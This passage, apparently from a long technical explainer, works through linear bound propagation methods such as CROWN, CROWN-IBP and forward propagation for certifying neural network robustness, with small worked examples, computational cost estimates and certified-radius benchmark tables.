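Every run goes all the way back to the input, whereas interval bound propagation goes back only to the previous layer's limits.

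A method that estimates these limits without guaranteeing them shows how much the certificate depends on them. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) samples inputs from the ball and uses the smallest and largest pre-activation observed at each neuron as its limits. An input outside the sample may push a neuron beyond these limits, where the lines need not enclose the activation function, so the bound holds only with a stated confidence. With 99% confidence or more, the paper reports radii up to 3.62 times those of worst-case verifiers. Some of that gain comes from removing slack in the worst-case limits, and some from accepting a small risk of error.

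### The example network

In the example network, $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ both range exactly over $[-2, 2]$. CROWN's published rule gives both neurons the lower line $z$ and the upper line $z/2 + 1$. The limits of the second layer then come from four short runs:

$$y_1 = a_1 + a_2 \;\ge\; z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1 \;\ge\; -2,$$
$$y_1 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}z_1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}z_2 + 1 = x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3,$$
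$$y_2 = a_1 - a_2 \;\ge\; z_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}z_2 - 1 = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{3}{2}x_2 - 1 \;\ge\; -3,$$
$$y_2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}z_1 + 1 - z_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{3}{2}x_2 + 1 \;\le\; 3.$$

So $y_1$ lies in $[-2, 3]$ and $y_2$ in $[-3, 3]$. The margin is $4.75 - b_1 - b_2$. Since $b_1$ and $b_2$ both have negative coefficients, the run uses their upper lines, $b_1 \le 0.6y_1 + 1.2$ and $b_2 \le 0.5y_2 + 1.5$. The table shows the margin's lower bound at each step back to the input. Its last column gives the bound obtained by stopping at that step and setting each variable to the end of its interval that minimizes the expression.

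| Step | Lower bound on the margin | Result of stopping here |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $4.75 - b_1 - b_2$ | $-1.25$ |
| Lines for $b$ | $2.05 - 0.6y_1 - 0.5y_2$ | $-1.25$ |
| Second layer's weights | $2.05 - 1.1a_1 - 0.1a_2$ | $-0.35$ |
| Lines for $a$ | $0.85 - 0.55z_1 - 0.05z_2$ | $-0.35$ |
| First layer's weights | $0.85 - 0.6x_1 - 0.5x_2$ | $-0.25$ |

The certified lower bound is $0.85 - 0.6 - 0.5 = -0.25$, attained at the corner $(1,1)$. This is tighter than the $-1.25$ from interval bound propagation, but still too loose to certify the network. The true minimum margin is 0.75, and the bound falls below it because the chords overestimate the ReLUs at that corner.

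The last column improves only at steps that substitute a layer's weights. Before the second layer's weights are substituted, the bound must cover the case where $y_1 = 3$ and $y_2 = 3$ at once. Afterwards, $a_2$ appears with coefficient $-0.6$ from $y_1$ and $+0.5$ from $y_2$, which nearly cancel. Replacing a neuron by a line can never raise the bounding function, but it keeps the expression linear so that terms can cancel at the next weight substitution.

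### Why the two logits come first

A verifier could instead find a lower bound for $f_1$ and an upper bound for $f_2$ and subtract. Zhang and colleagues in fact state their certification condition in this form and mention in a footnote that merging the two rows of the last layer improves it. On the example network, separate runs give

$$f_1 = 4.75 - b_2 \;\ge\; 2.75 + 0.25x_1 - 0.75x_2 \;\ge\; 1.75, \qquad f_2 = b_1 \;\le\; 2.4 + 0.6x_1 \;\le\; 3,$$

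and hence a margin of at least $1.75 - 3 = -1.25$. This is no better than interval bound propagation.

Bounding the logits separately lowers the margin bound by 1 here, in two equal parts. The first arises because the bound on $f_1$ is smallest at $(-1, 1)$ and the bound on $f_2$ is largest where $x_1 = 1$, and no input satisfies both. Subtracting the two linear functions before minimising gives $0.35 - 0.35x_1 - 0.75x_2$, which raises the margin bound by 0.5 to $-0.75$.

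The other 0.5 comes from $a_2$. Its coefficient is $+0.5$ in the bound on $f_1$, so that bound uses its lower line, and $-0.6$ in the negated bound on $f_2$, which uses its upper line. Merging the logits first gives $a_2$ a net coefficient of $-0.1$, so the bound uses only the upper line.

Tools extend the same idea to other properties. Luna, a bound propagator by LeCates and Wu, appends any set of linear output constraints to the network as one more linear layer. For example, to check that two outputs satisfy $y_1 \le y_2$, it bounds $y_1 - y_2$.

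### Cost

Suppose every layer has $n$ neurons. The runs for the $n$ neurons of layer $k$ all pass through the same weight matrices, so a program stacks their coefficient rows into one $n \times n$ matrix. Each step back then costs one product of two $n \times n$ matrices, or about $n^3$ multiplications. The runs from layer $k$ take $k - 1$ steps, and over all layers this adds up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} (k-1)\, n^3 = \frac{m(m-1)}{2}\, n^3 = O(m^2 n^3).$$

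Computing upper as well as lower limits doubles the constant. Choosing lines and adding up intercepts takes only about $n^2$ operations per step.

Nearly all of this computation goes into finding the hidden neurons' limits. For a seven-layer network with 1,000 neurons per layer, these limits require 30 products of $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ matrices. The final run for one margin multiplies a single row by six such matrices, which takes about one five-thousandth as much computation.

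Zhang and colleagues' timings roughly agree with this count. They certified two ReLU networks for photographs of 3,072 numbers each, one with seven layers of 1,024 neurons and one with six layers of 2,048. Based on the number of multiplications, the second should take 3.8 times as long. Its average times were 3.0 to 3.3 times as long, including the search for the largest radius.

### Cheaper limits, and when they are better

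Most of the computation goes into bounding the hidden neurons. CROWN-IBP, better known as part of a training method, reduces this work by taking all the hidden limits from interval bound propagation and making a single backward run from the margin. For one margin this takes $O(mn^2)$ time, about as much as evaluating the network a few times. LeCates and Wu describe the resulting bounds as less precise. This is to be expected for deep networks, where intervals widen from layer to layer.

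On the example network, however, CROWN-IBP gives the better bound. Interval arithmetic puts $y_1$ in $[0, 4]$ and $y_2$ in $[-2, 2]$. The interval for $y_2$ is narrower than CROWN's $[-3, 3]$, and the interval for $y_1$ has a tighter lower limit but a looser upper limit. Because $y_1$ is never negative, $b_1 = y_1$ exactly. The backward run then yields $1.75 - x_1 - 0.5x_2$, whose minimum of $0.25$ certifies the network.

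| Source of the limits | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | Lower bound on the margin | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | $[-2, 3]$ | $[-3, 3]$ | $0.85 - 0.6x_1 - 0.5x_2$ | $-0.25$ |
| IBP (CROWN-IBP) | $[0, 4]$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $1.75 - x_1 - 0.5x_2$ | $0.25$ |
| IBP if stable, otherwise CROWN | $[0, 4]$ | $[-3, 3]$ | $1.25 - x_1 - 0.5x_2$ | $-0.25$ |
| Intersection of both | $[0, 3]$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $1.75 - x_1 - 0.5x_2$ | $0.25$ |

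CROWN's limits are worse here because the lower line $z$ falls to $-2$, although a ReLU is never negative, while interval arithmetic uses 0 as the lower limit. With the published choice of slopes, CROWN's bounds can therefore be looser than IBP's, although Luna's test suite checks that they are at least as tight on every test instance. Recursive backward runs are also not always the tightest way to get the hidden limits, though Li and colleagues call them the simplest and tightest.

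Even the final bound can come out worse than with interval arithmetic. Marzari and colleagues work through another small network, with inputs in $[-2, 2]$ and $[-1, 3]$:

$$z_1 = 2x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = -3x_1 + 4x_2, \quad y_1 = 4a_1 - 2a_2, \quad y_2 = 2a_1 + a_2, \quad f = -2b_1 + b_2.$$

The true minimum of $f$ is $-33$, and interval bound propagation gives a lower bound of $-56$. Marzari and colleagues take the limits on the hidden units from interval arithmetic, set every free lower slope to 0 for simplicity, and obtain $-42$ from one backward run. CROWN's published rule would choose slope 1 for $a_2$, since $z_2$ ranges over $[-10, 18]$. The lower line for $a_2$ would then fall to $-10$, and because $a_2$ has coefficient $+2.75$ in that run, the bound would drop to $-66$.

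A simple remedy is to compute both sets of limits and keep the larger lower limit and the smaller upper limit for each neuron. Both intervals contain every value the neuron can take, so their intersection does too, and the interval pass adds very little computation. However, narrower limits do not guarantee a better final bound, because they can switch the area rule's slope between 0 and 1.

### Skipping, sparsity and batching

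Once a fast method has proved that a ReLU is stable, the lines bounding that ReLU are exact, so tighter limits are unnecessary. Luna therefore runs interval bound propagation first and starts backward runs only from the neurons that remain unstable. If 100 of 1,000 neurons in a layer are unstable, the coefficient matrix has 100 rows instead of 1,000, and the layer's runs take a tenth of the computation.

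The shortcut is harmless because the lines of a stable ReLU do not depend on the exact values of the neuron's limits. LeCates and Wu justify it differently, claiming that a stable neuron's interval limits are already as tight as CROWN's. This does not hold for $y_1$ in the example, whose upper limit is 4 from IBP and 3 from CROWN. Luna also skips the backward runs for the first linear layer, where interval arithmetic on a box is exact.

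Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, allow another saving because each neuron in a convolutional layer reads only a small window of the layer before it. With $3 \times 3$ windows that move one pixel at a time, a neuron in the third layer depends on a $7 \times 7$ patch of the input, or 49 of the 1,024 positions in a $32 \times 32$ image. Its coefficients for all other positions are zero, so a program can store and multiply only those for the patch. The saving shrinks as the run starts from deeper layers and disappears once the run passes through a fully connected layer, where each neuron reads every position. In LeCates and Wu's experiments, both tools switched automatically between full matrices and patches.

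Graphics processors (GPUs) suit the method because it consists almost entirely of matrix products. The rows for different neurons, rival classes and images do not depend on one another, so a program can process them together. Li and colleagues report bounding tens of thousands of subregions of the input at once. On a set of image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, one of LeCates and Wu's tools finished 100 of 200 problems within five minutes each on 40 processor cores. With a GPU, it finished all 200, in 25 seconds on average.

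### Forward propagation of linear bounds

Forward propagation works from the input to the margin instead. It gives every neuron linear lower and upper bounds in terms of the input, computing each layer's bounds from those of the layer before. This also produces the limits $l$ and $u$, so they need no separate runs. With $d$ inputs, each layer takes about $n^2 d$ multiplications, so the whole network takes $O(mn^2d)$ instead of $O(m^2n^3)$. This greatly reduces the computation for a controller with two inputs, but helps little for an image classifier, which may have more inputs than neurons per layer.

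The price is that forward propagation has to choose lines before it knows how later layers will use a neuron. In the example network it stores $y_1 \le x_1 + 2$, which uses the upper line of $a_2$, and $y_2 \le -0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 1$, which uses its lower line. Inserting these into the margin gives

$$4.75 - \big(0.6(x_1 + 2) + 1.2\big) - \big(0.5(-0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 1) + 1.5\big) = 0.35 - 0.35x_1 - 0.75x_2,$$

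with a minimum of $-0.75$, compared with $-0.25$ for the backward run. This is the function that resulted from subtracting the separate bounds on the two logits, and for the same reason: $a_2$ contributes through both of its lines, although its net coefficient is only $-0.1$.

One can also combine the two directions, using a forward pass for the hidden limits and one backward run for the margin. On the example network this still gives $-0.25$, because $y_1$ and $y_2$ have only one layer of ReLUs beneath them, so either direction gives them the same limits.

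### Residual connections and general graphs

The recursion so far assumes that each layer feeds only the next, but many networks are structured differently. A residual connection, for instance, adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer, so the same values reach the margin by two routes. In his 2021 slides, Zhang lists this limitation as a practical weakness of the original CROWN, since every new architecture needed its own derivation and code.

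The general version treats the network as a computation graph, in which each node performs one operation, such as a matrix product, an addition or a ReLU, on the results of earlier nodes. In Li and colleagues' version of the algorithm, every node $i$ holds a coefficient row $A_i$, initially 1 at the output and 0 elsewhere. Let $L_{ij}$ and $U_{ij}$ be the coefficients of the node's lower and upper linear bounds on its input $j$. When the algorithm processes node $i$, it updates each input by

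$$A_j \leftarrow A_j + A_i^{+} L_{ij} + A_i^{-} U_{ij},$$

where $A_i^{+}$ keeps the positive entries of $A_i$ and $A_i^{-}$ the negative ones. For a chain of layers this is the recursion above. For a node with two inputs, such as a product, each input receives its own coefficient from the bounding plane.

The backward pass can process a node only after every node that uses its value has contributed. Suppose a neuron's value reaches the margin with coefficient $0.5$ through a residual connection and $-0.6$ through the layers that it bypasses. The total is $-0.1$, so the neuron needs the upper line. Choosing a line for each route separately would be sound but looser, as with the two logits, and ignoring the second route would be unsound. Both Li and colleagues' algorithm and Luna therefore count how many of each node's dependents have yet to contribute. Passing a constant along both routes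 would count it twice, so Li and colleagues add constants to a single running total, whereas Luna sends each constant along one route only.

This procedure closely resembles backpropagation, which computes a network's gradient. Zhang describes CROWN as a generalised gradient. If the ball shrinks to a point, every neuron's limits coincide, the slopes of its lines become the derivative of its activation function, and $A^{(0)}$ is the gradient of the margin. Once the hidden limits are available, a backward run also takes about as long as a gradient computation.

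The library auto_LiRPA, which Kaidi Xu, Zhouxing Shi, Huan Zhang and colleagues presented in 2020, uses this resemblance. A user defines a network as usual in the machine-learning framework PyTorch, and the library traverses the network's graph and returns bounds, much as PyTorch returns gradients. alpha-beta-CROWN gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA.

Luna (2026) implements the same family of methods in C++, so verifiers written in that language don't have to call Python. LeCates and Wu compared it with auto_LiRPA on the 11 of 16 regular benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition whose operations Luna supports. They used 20 rounds of alpha-CROWN, which repeats the backward runs while adjusting the lower slopes. On CPUs, Luna's average output intervals were narrower than auto_LiRPA's on five benchmarks, equal on four and at most 0.22% wider on two. Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 problems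 within five minutes each, compared with 1,887 for auto_LiRPA.

Luna's average time was also lower on every benchmark, but part of that lead has nothing to do with computing bounds. On tiny networks, where the analysis takes almost no time, Luna needed 0.53 seconds and auto_LiRPA about 4.8, mostly to start Python and PyTorch. Subtracting these start-up times gives a rough idea of the time spent on the analysis itself:

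| Benchmark (processor cores only) | Luna, total | auto_LiRPA, total | Luna, less start-up | auto_LiRPA, less start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 0.47 s | 5.10 s | about 0 s | 0.3 s |
| Malware classification | 4.26 s | 5.30 s | 3.7 s | 0.5 s |
| CORA image classifiers | 8.37 s | 9.53 s | 7.8 s | 4.7 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 18.63 s | 45.03 s | 18.1 s | 40.2 s |
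| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 44.88 s | 136.59 s | 44.4 s | 131.8 s |

By this estimate, auto_LiRPA would be faster on five of the eleven benchmarks, while Luna would still be clearly faster on the two slowest. LeCates and Wu found that auto_LiRPA was faster on some properties of one benchmark, probably because it has special code for common output constraints. Start-up time matters when a verifier launches a new process for each of a thousand small problems, but not when it loads the library once.

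## From a linear function to a certified radius

The backward pass produces a linear function of the input, $Ax + d$, that never exceeds the margin inside the ball. Its minimum over the ball is the certified lower bound, and a short formula gives this minimum without any search.

### The minimum over a ball

Write the input as $x = x_0 + \delta$ with $\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon$. Then $Ax + d = (Ax_0 + d) + A\delta$. The bracket is the function's value at the centre, so only $A\delta$ varies. Hölder's inequality limits how far it can move:

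$$|A\delta| \le \lVert A \rVert_q \, \lVert \delta \rVert_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The $\ell_q$ norm is the dual norm of $\ell_p$. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, the dual of $\ell_1$ is $\ell_\infty$, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual. For $p = \infty$ the inequality is easy to check: no coordinate changes by more than $\epsilon$, so the sum of the products $A_i\delta_i$ cannot exceed $\epsilon$ times the sum of the $|A_i|$. It follows that $A\delta \ge -\epsilon\lVert A\rVert_q$, and

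$$\min_{\lVert x - x_0 \rVert_p \le \epsilon} (Ax + d) \;=\; Ax_0 + d - \epsilon\,\lVert A \rVert_q.$$

This is an equality because some input in the ball reaches the limit. For $1 < p < \infty$, take

$$\delta_i = -\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(A_i)\left(\frac{|A_i|}{\lVert A\rVert_q}\right)^{q-1}.$$

Multiplying each $\delta_i$ by $A_i$ and summing over $i$ gives $-\epsilon \lVert A\rVert_q$. Since $(q-1)p = q$, the $p$-th powers of the $|\delta_i|$ add up to $\epsilon^p$, so this input lies on the edge of the ball.

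For $p = 2$, the worst perturbation is $\delta = -\epsilon A / \lVert A \rVert_2$, which points directly opposite the coefficient vector. For $p = \infty$, every coordinate moves by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its coefficient, to a corner of the ball. For $p = 1$, only the coordinate with the largest absolute coefficient moves, by $\epsilon$ against the sign of that coefficient.

The worst input for the linear function need not be an adversarial example, because the margin there may be higher than the function's value. Evaluating the network at that input is still worthwhile because it takes almost no time and gives an upper bound on the true minimum margin. On the example network, the input is $(1,1)$, the corner where the true minimum occurs, and projected gradient descent often missed it.

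### Valid pixel ranges

The formula covers the whole ball, but an image has limits of its own. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a black pixel cannot get any darker. For $p = \infty$ this is simple to include, because each pixel still has its own interval, from $\max(0, x_{0,i} - \epsilon)$ to $\min(1, x_{0,i} + \epsilon)$. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, give the minimum for sets with a separate half-width $r_i$ in each coordinate. For $p = \infty$ and a centre $\hat{x}$, it is

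$$A\hat{x} + d - \sum_i |A_i|\, r_i.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a black pixel has the interval $[0, 0.1]$, so its centre and half-width are both 0.05. If its coefficient is 2, its smallest contribution is 0, but the formula for the whole ball gives $-0.2$. If its coefficient is $-2$, both formulas give $-0.2$. Clipping therefore tightens the bound only where the worst input in the ball would leave the valid range.

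For $p = 1$, the worst input comes from changing the pixel with the largest coefficient until it reaches its limit, then the pixel with the next largest, and so on until the budget is used up. For $p = 2$, each pixel moves in proportion to its coefficient until it reaches its limit, and a one-dimensional search finds the proportion that uses up the budget. A verifier can also ignore the valid pixel range. The resulting bound is still sound because it holds over the whole ball, including every valid image in it, but it may be looser.

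### Three balls around one input

On the example network, CROWN's linear bound for the square was $0.85 - 0.6x_1 - 0.5x_2$. It is also valid on the $\ell_2$ disc and the $\ell_1$ diamond of radius 1, because both lie inside the square. The intermediate bounds hold for every input in the square, so the lines still enclose the ReLUs on any part of it. A disc of radius 1.2 extends beyond the square, and the bound is not guaranteed to hold there.

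The formula now gives three different minima from the same function. Recomputing the intermediate bounds for each ball raises two of them considerably:

| Ball of radius 1 | Dual norm of $(-0.6, -0.5)$ | Worst input | Minimum, limits from the square | Minimum, limits recomputed | True minimum margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 1.1 | $(1, 1)$ | $-0.25$ | $-0.25$ | 0.75 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.78 | $(0.77, 0.64)$ | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
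| $\ell_1$ | 0.6 | $(1, 0)$ | 0.25 | 1.75 | 2.75 |

The improvement comes from narrower intervals. On the disc, $z_1$ and $z_2$ range only over $[-1.41, 1.41]$, and on the diamond over $[-1, 1]$, so the chords over the ReLUs are lower. The linear bound becomes about $1.74 - 0.55x_1 - 0.5x_2$ on the disc and $2.25 - 0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$ on the diamond.

### From one ball to the largest one

So far $\epsilon$ has been fixed. To find a certified radius, a verifier searches for an $\epsilon$, preferably large, at which the certified lower bound is positive.

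In the example this takes one division. The centre is the origin and the hidden layers have no biases, so halving $\epsilon$ halves every limit on every hidden neuron. The slopes of the lines stay the same and their intercepts halve too. The bound therefore falls from 4.75 at a constant rate:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin, $\ell_\infty$ ball | Positive for every $\epsilon$ below |
|---|---|---|
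| IBP | $4.75 - 6\epsilon$ | 0.79 |
| CROWN | $4.75 - 5\epsilon$ | 0.95 |
| CROWN-IBP | $4.75 - 4.5\epsilon$ | 1.06 |
| True minimum | $4.75 - 4\epsilon$ | 1.1875 |

The last two rows assume that inputs may lie outside $[-1, 1]$. If inputs were restricted to that range, a larger $\epsilon$ would add no new inputs, and the network would be safe at every radius because the true minimum on the square is 0.75.

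In general the bound is not linear in $\epsilon$. The formula contains $\epsilon$ as a factor, but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, $A$ and $d$ depend on it as well, because they depend on the hidden neurons' limits. Moving the centre of the example to $(0, 0.5)$ is enough to show this. Up to $\epsilon = 0.25$ every neuron is stable and the bound equals the true minimum, $3.75 - 4\epsilon$. Beyond that point all four neurons are unstable and CROWN's bound becomes

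$$4.75 - \frac{23\epsilon^2 + 2.5\epsilon - 0.0625}{5\epsilon - 0.25}.$$

Even for two inputs and four neurons this is an awkward expression, and for a large network nobody would write it down. Zhang and colleagues use binary search instead. They pick an $\epsilon$, recompute all the limits, and increase $\epsilon$ if the bound is positive or decrease it otherwise. Starting from the range $[0, 1]$, the search around $(0, 0.5)$ begins as follows:

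| $\epsilon$ tried | CROWN's bound | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | $[0.5, 1]$ |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | $[0.75, 1]$ |
| 0.875 | $-0.03$ | $[0.75, 0.875]$ |
| 0.8125 | 0.25 | $[0.8125, 0.875]$ |
| 0.84375 | 0.11 | $[0.84375, 0.875]$ |

The search converges to 0.868, while the true radius is 0.9375. The program must return the lower end of the range, which is the last value that passed. Each step repeats the whole computation, and Weng and colleagues allowed at most 15 steps, which would narrow this range to about 0.00003.

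A failed test can still certify a smaller radius. At the original centre, CROWN's test fails at $\epsilon = 1$, but the linear lower bound it produced, $0.85 - 0.6x_1 - 0.5x_2$, remains valid on every smaller ball. This bound is positive throughout the ball as long as $1.1\epsilon < 0.85$, which certifies a radius of 0.77.

Any $\epsilon$ that passes the test is a valid certificate, but the search may miss larger ones because it relies on the test passing up to some radius and failing beyond it. The area rule can break this pattern. Suppose the margin is $0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(y) - y$, which is never below 0.5. If $y$ has the limits $[-1, 0.9]$ at one radius, the rule gives the lower line 0, and the bound is $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$. If the limits at a larger radius are $[-1.2, 1.3]$, the rule gives the lower line $y$, which cancels the $-y$ in the margin, and the bound is 0.5. The test therefore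 fails on the smaller ball but passes on the larger one, which proves that both are safe because the larger ball contains the smaller.

The certified radius for the prediction as a whole is the smallest of the radii against the individual rivals.

### The 2018 evaluation

Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on fully connected networks that classify images from MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 greyscale pixels) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels). They reused Weng and colleagues' trained ReLU networks, 100 test images and random rival classes. They skipped images that a network misclassified and ran CROWN in a single thread on a 2 GHz processor.

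The table gives average $\ell_\infty$ radii. The attack column shows the average size of the smallest successful perturbation that Weng and colleagues found. They used an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which usually outperformed projected gradient descent in their tests.

| Network (layers × neurons per hidden layer) | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Attack | Attack ÷ CROWN | CROWN's time per image |
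|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.03083 | 0.03353 | 0.1291 | 3.9 | 0.17 s |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.02216 | 0.02576 | 0.1484 | 5.8 | 1.4 s |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 0.1303 | 13 | 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.00170 | 0.00212 | 0.0235 | 11 | 37 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 2,048 | 0.00090 | 0.00114 | 0.0187 | 16 | 49 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 0.0218 | 13 | 17 s |

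CROWN's lead over Fast-Lin is only 9% on the shallowest digit network and grows with depth. But the certified radius shrinks quickly as layers are added. It drops by 70% between two and four layers, while the perturbation the attack needs stays about the same size.

A random rival is also an easier opponent than the most dangerous one. Against the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score, CROWN's average radius falls from 0.00997 to 0.00861 on the four-layer digit network and from 0.00169 to 0.00148 on the seven-layer photograph network. The average radius against all nine rivals together can be no larger than these lower figures. (Later work often fixes $\epsilon$ instead and reports verified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies.)

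Zhang and colleagues do not state the scale of the inputs, which is needed to relate these radii to visible changes. Weng and colleagues trained some of their digit networks against perturbations of 0.3, and *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, 2019) uses the same value for digits with pixels between 0 and 1. If the pixels in the CROWN experiments also spanned a range of width 1, one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image would be $1/255$, or about 0.0039.

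On that assumption, CROWN's average radius on the four-layer digit network is 2.5 steps and Fast-Lin's is 2.1. Either radius covers a change of up to two whole steps in every pixel at once. On the seven-layer photograph network, the radius is 0.43 of a step. A ball that small contains no 8-bit image except the original, so the certificate is informative only for inputs with finer gradations.

On the same photograph network, CROWN's average radius is larger for the other norms, at 0.075 for $\ell_2$ and 1.09 for $\ell_1$. The $\ell_2$ radius covers a change of 19 steps in one colour value of one pixel, and the $\ell_1$ radius covers any change to that value. Much of the difference comes from the dual norm. If all 3,072 coefficients were equal in size, the penalty per unit of $\epsilon$ would be 55 times as large for $\ell_\infty$ as for $\ell_2$, and 55 times as large for $\ell_2$ as for $\ell_1$.

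A method based on Lipschitz constants sometimes certifies a larger radius than CROWN. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the margin can change within the ball, and dividing the margin at the centre by this constant gives a certified radius. The crudest limit is the product of the norms of the weight matrices. On the example network it is $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$, which gives a radius of 0.59, and on the four-layer digit network it gives an average radius of only 0.00001. Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lip computes a sharper limit by checking which ReLUs can switch. For $\ell_1$ balls on the two-layer digit network, it certified an average radius of 5.10, compared with 4.18 for CROWN and 4.47 for a linear program. With four layers, its radius was 0.73 and CROWN's was 1.88.

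### Against exact answers

To find out how much of the gap is due to weak proofs, Weng and colleagues trained digit networks with only 20 neurons per hidden layer, small enough for Reluplex to find the exact smallest successful perturbation. They also solved linear programs with a triangle at every unstable neuron. The slower version, LP-Full, solves such programs for the limits of the hidden neurons as well as for the margin. The average $\ell_\infty$ radii and times against a random rival were:

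| Method | 2 layers | Time | 3 layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | 0.0309 | 3 ms | 0.0229 | 6 ms |
| LP-Full | 0.0319 | 1.9 s | 0.0246 | 7.2 s |
| Reluplex (exact) | 0.0777 | 38 s | 0.0682 | 11.6 hours |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.0806 | | 0.0811 | |

The exact values are 2.5 and 3 times Fast-Lin's. The attack's values are 4% and 19% above the exact ones, so on these networks most of the gap between Fast-Lin and the attack comes from Fast-Lin's loose bounds.

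Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN achieved the largest lower bounds in their comparison on small networks. This can only hold among the fast methods, because CROWN's two lines always enclose the triangle, so an exactly solved LP-Full gives a bound at least as high. For $\ell_\infty$ balls, LP-Full takes hundreds of times as long as Fast-Lin and closes only 2% of the gap between Fast-Lin's radius and the exact radius with two layers, and 4% with three, so CROWN can gain little over Fast-Lin. For $\ell_2$ balls, where separate intervals for each neuron fit the round set of reachable values badly, LP-Full's radii are larger than Fast-Lin's by 46% with two layers and 53% with three.

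## Where the looseness comes from

On the small digit networks that Reluplex could solve, loose certified bounds accounted for most of the gap between those bounds and the ones found by attacks. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural controllers, points out that linear relaxation is exact at affine layers and inexact only at nonlinearities, so backward substitution lets us trace the looseness to individual neurons.

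### An exact account at each input

Take any input $x$ in the ball, and let $v^{(k)}_i$ be the pre-activations that the real network computes for it. When the backward run reaches layer $k$, it replaces each $A^{(k)}_i \sigma(v^{(k)}_i)$ with $A^{(k)}_i (s_i v^{(k)}_i + t_i)$. The sign rule picks a line below the function for a positive coefficient and a line above it for a negative one. Either way the expression falls by the absolute coefficient times the vertical distance between the function and the line. Adding up these falls over all layers gives

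$$g(x) - \big(A^{(0)}x + d^{(0)}\big) = \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \sum_i \big|A^{(k)}_i\big| \cdot \big|\sigma(v^{(k)}_i) - (s_i v^{(k)}_i + t_i)\big|.$$

The left side is the slack at $x$, and each term on the right is one neuron's contribution to it. On the example network, CROWN's linear bound is smallest at $x = (1,1)$, where the terms are:

| Pre-activation | Value at $(1,1)$ | Coefficient | ReLU | Upper line | Contribution |
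|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 2 | $-1$ | 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| $y_2$ | 2 | $-1$ | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| $z_1$ | 2 | $-1.1$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $z_2$ | 0 | $-0.1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The neurons' contributions sum to 1.0, the difference between the true margin of 0.75 and the linear bound of $-0.25$. The neuron $z_1$ has the largest coefficient but contributes nothing, because it is at the upper end of its interval, where the chord meets the ReLU. The neuron $z_2$ is at 0, where the chord is farthest from the ReLU, but its coefficient is small.

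At the centre of the square the contributions add up to 3.9, which does no harm because the margin there is 4.75. What counts is the slack near the bottom of the two functions. Write $E(x)$ for the sum above, $x^*$ for the input where the margin is smallest, and $\hat{x}$ for the input where the linear bound is smallest. Then

$$E(x^*) \;\le\; \text{slack} \;\le\; E(\hat{x}).$$

The first inequality holds because the linear bound at $\hat{x}$ is no higher than at $x^*$, and the second because the margin at $\hat{x}$ is no lower than at $x^*$. On the example network both inputs are $(1,1)$, so all three numbers equal 1.0.

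They can also be far apart. On the other small network, from Marzari and colleagues, the true minimum is $-33$, and a backward run with interval limits and lower slopes of 0 gave $-42$. The linear bound in that run is $-1.75x_1 - 0.875x_2 - 35.875$, which is smallest at $(2, 3)$. The real output there is $-12$, so the contributions add up to 30. The real output is smallest at $(2, 1.5)$, where the contributions add up to 7.69. The slack is 9, of which 7.69 comes from the lines at the true worst input. The other 1.31 arises because the linear function keeps falling between $(2, 1.5)$ and $(2, 3)$ while the real output rises.

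A single linear function can bound the output over the whole ball without adding any looseness. The constant $-33$ is a linear function that lies on or below the real output everywhere in the ball and has no slack. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) observes that the best linear lower bound is always exactly tight in this sense, but that the set of all valid linear bounds is intractable to work with. CROWN is limited to the linear functions it can build from one line per neuron, and each line has to hold for every input in the ball.

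### The distance between parallel bounds

A related identity covers the case where every neuron's two lines have the same slope. Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, prove it for networks whose activation functions are polynomials, and the same argument works for the equal-slope lines of Fast-Lin. The upper and lower linear functions $U$ and $L$ then have identical coefficients, and their distance is

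$$U(x) - L(x) = \sum_{k} \sum_i \big|A^{(k)}_i\big|\, \beta^{(k)}_i,$$

where $\beta^{(k)}_i$ is the vertical distance between the neuron's two lines. The right side does not depend on $x$, so a single number describes the looseness over the whole ball.

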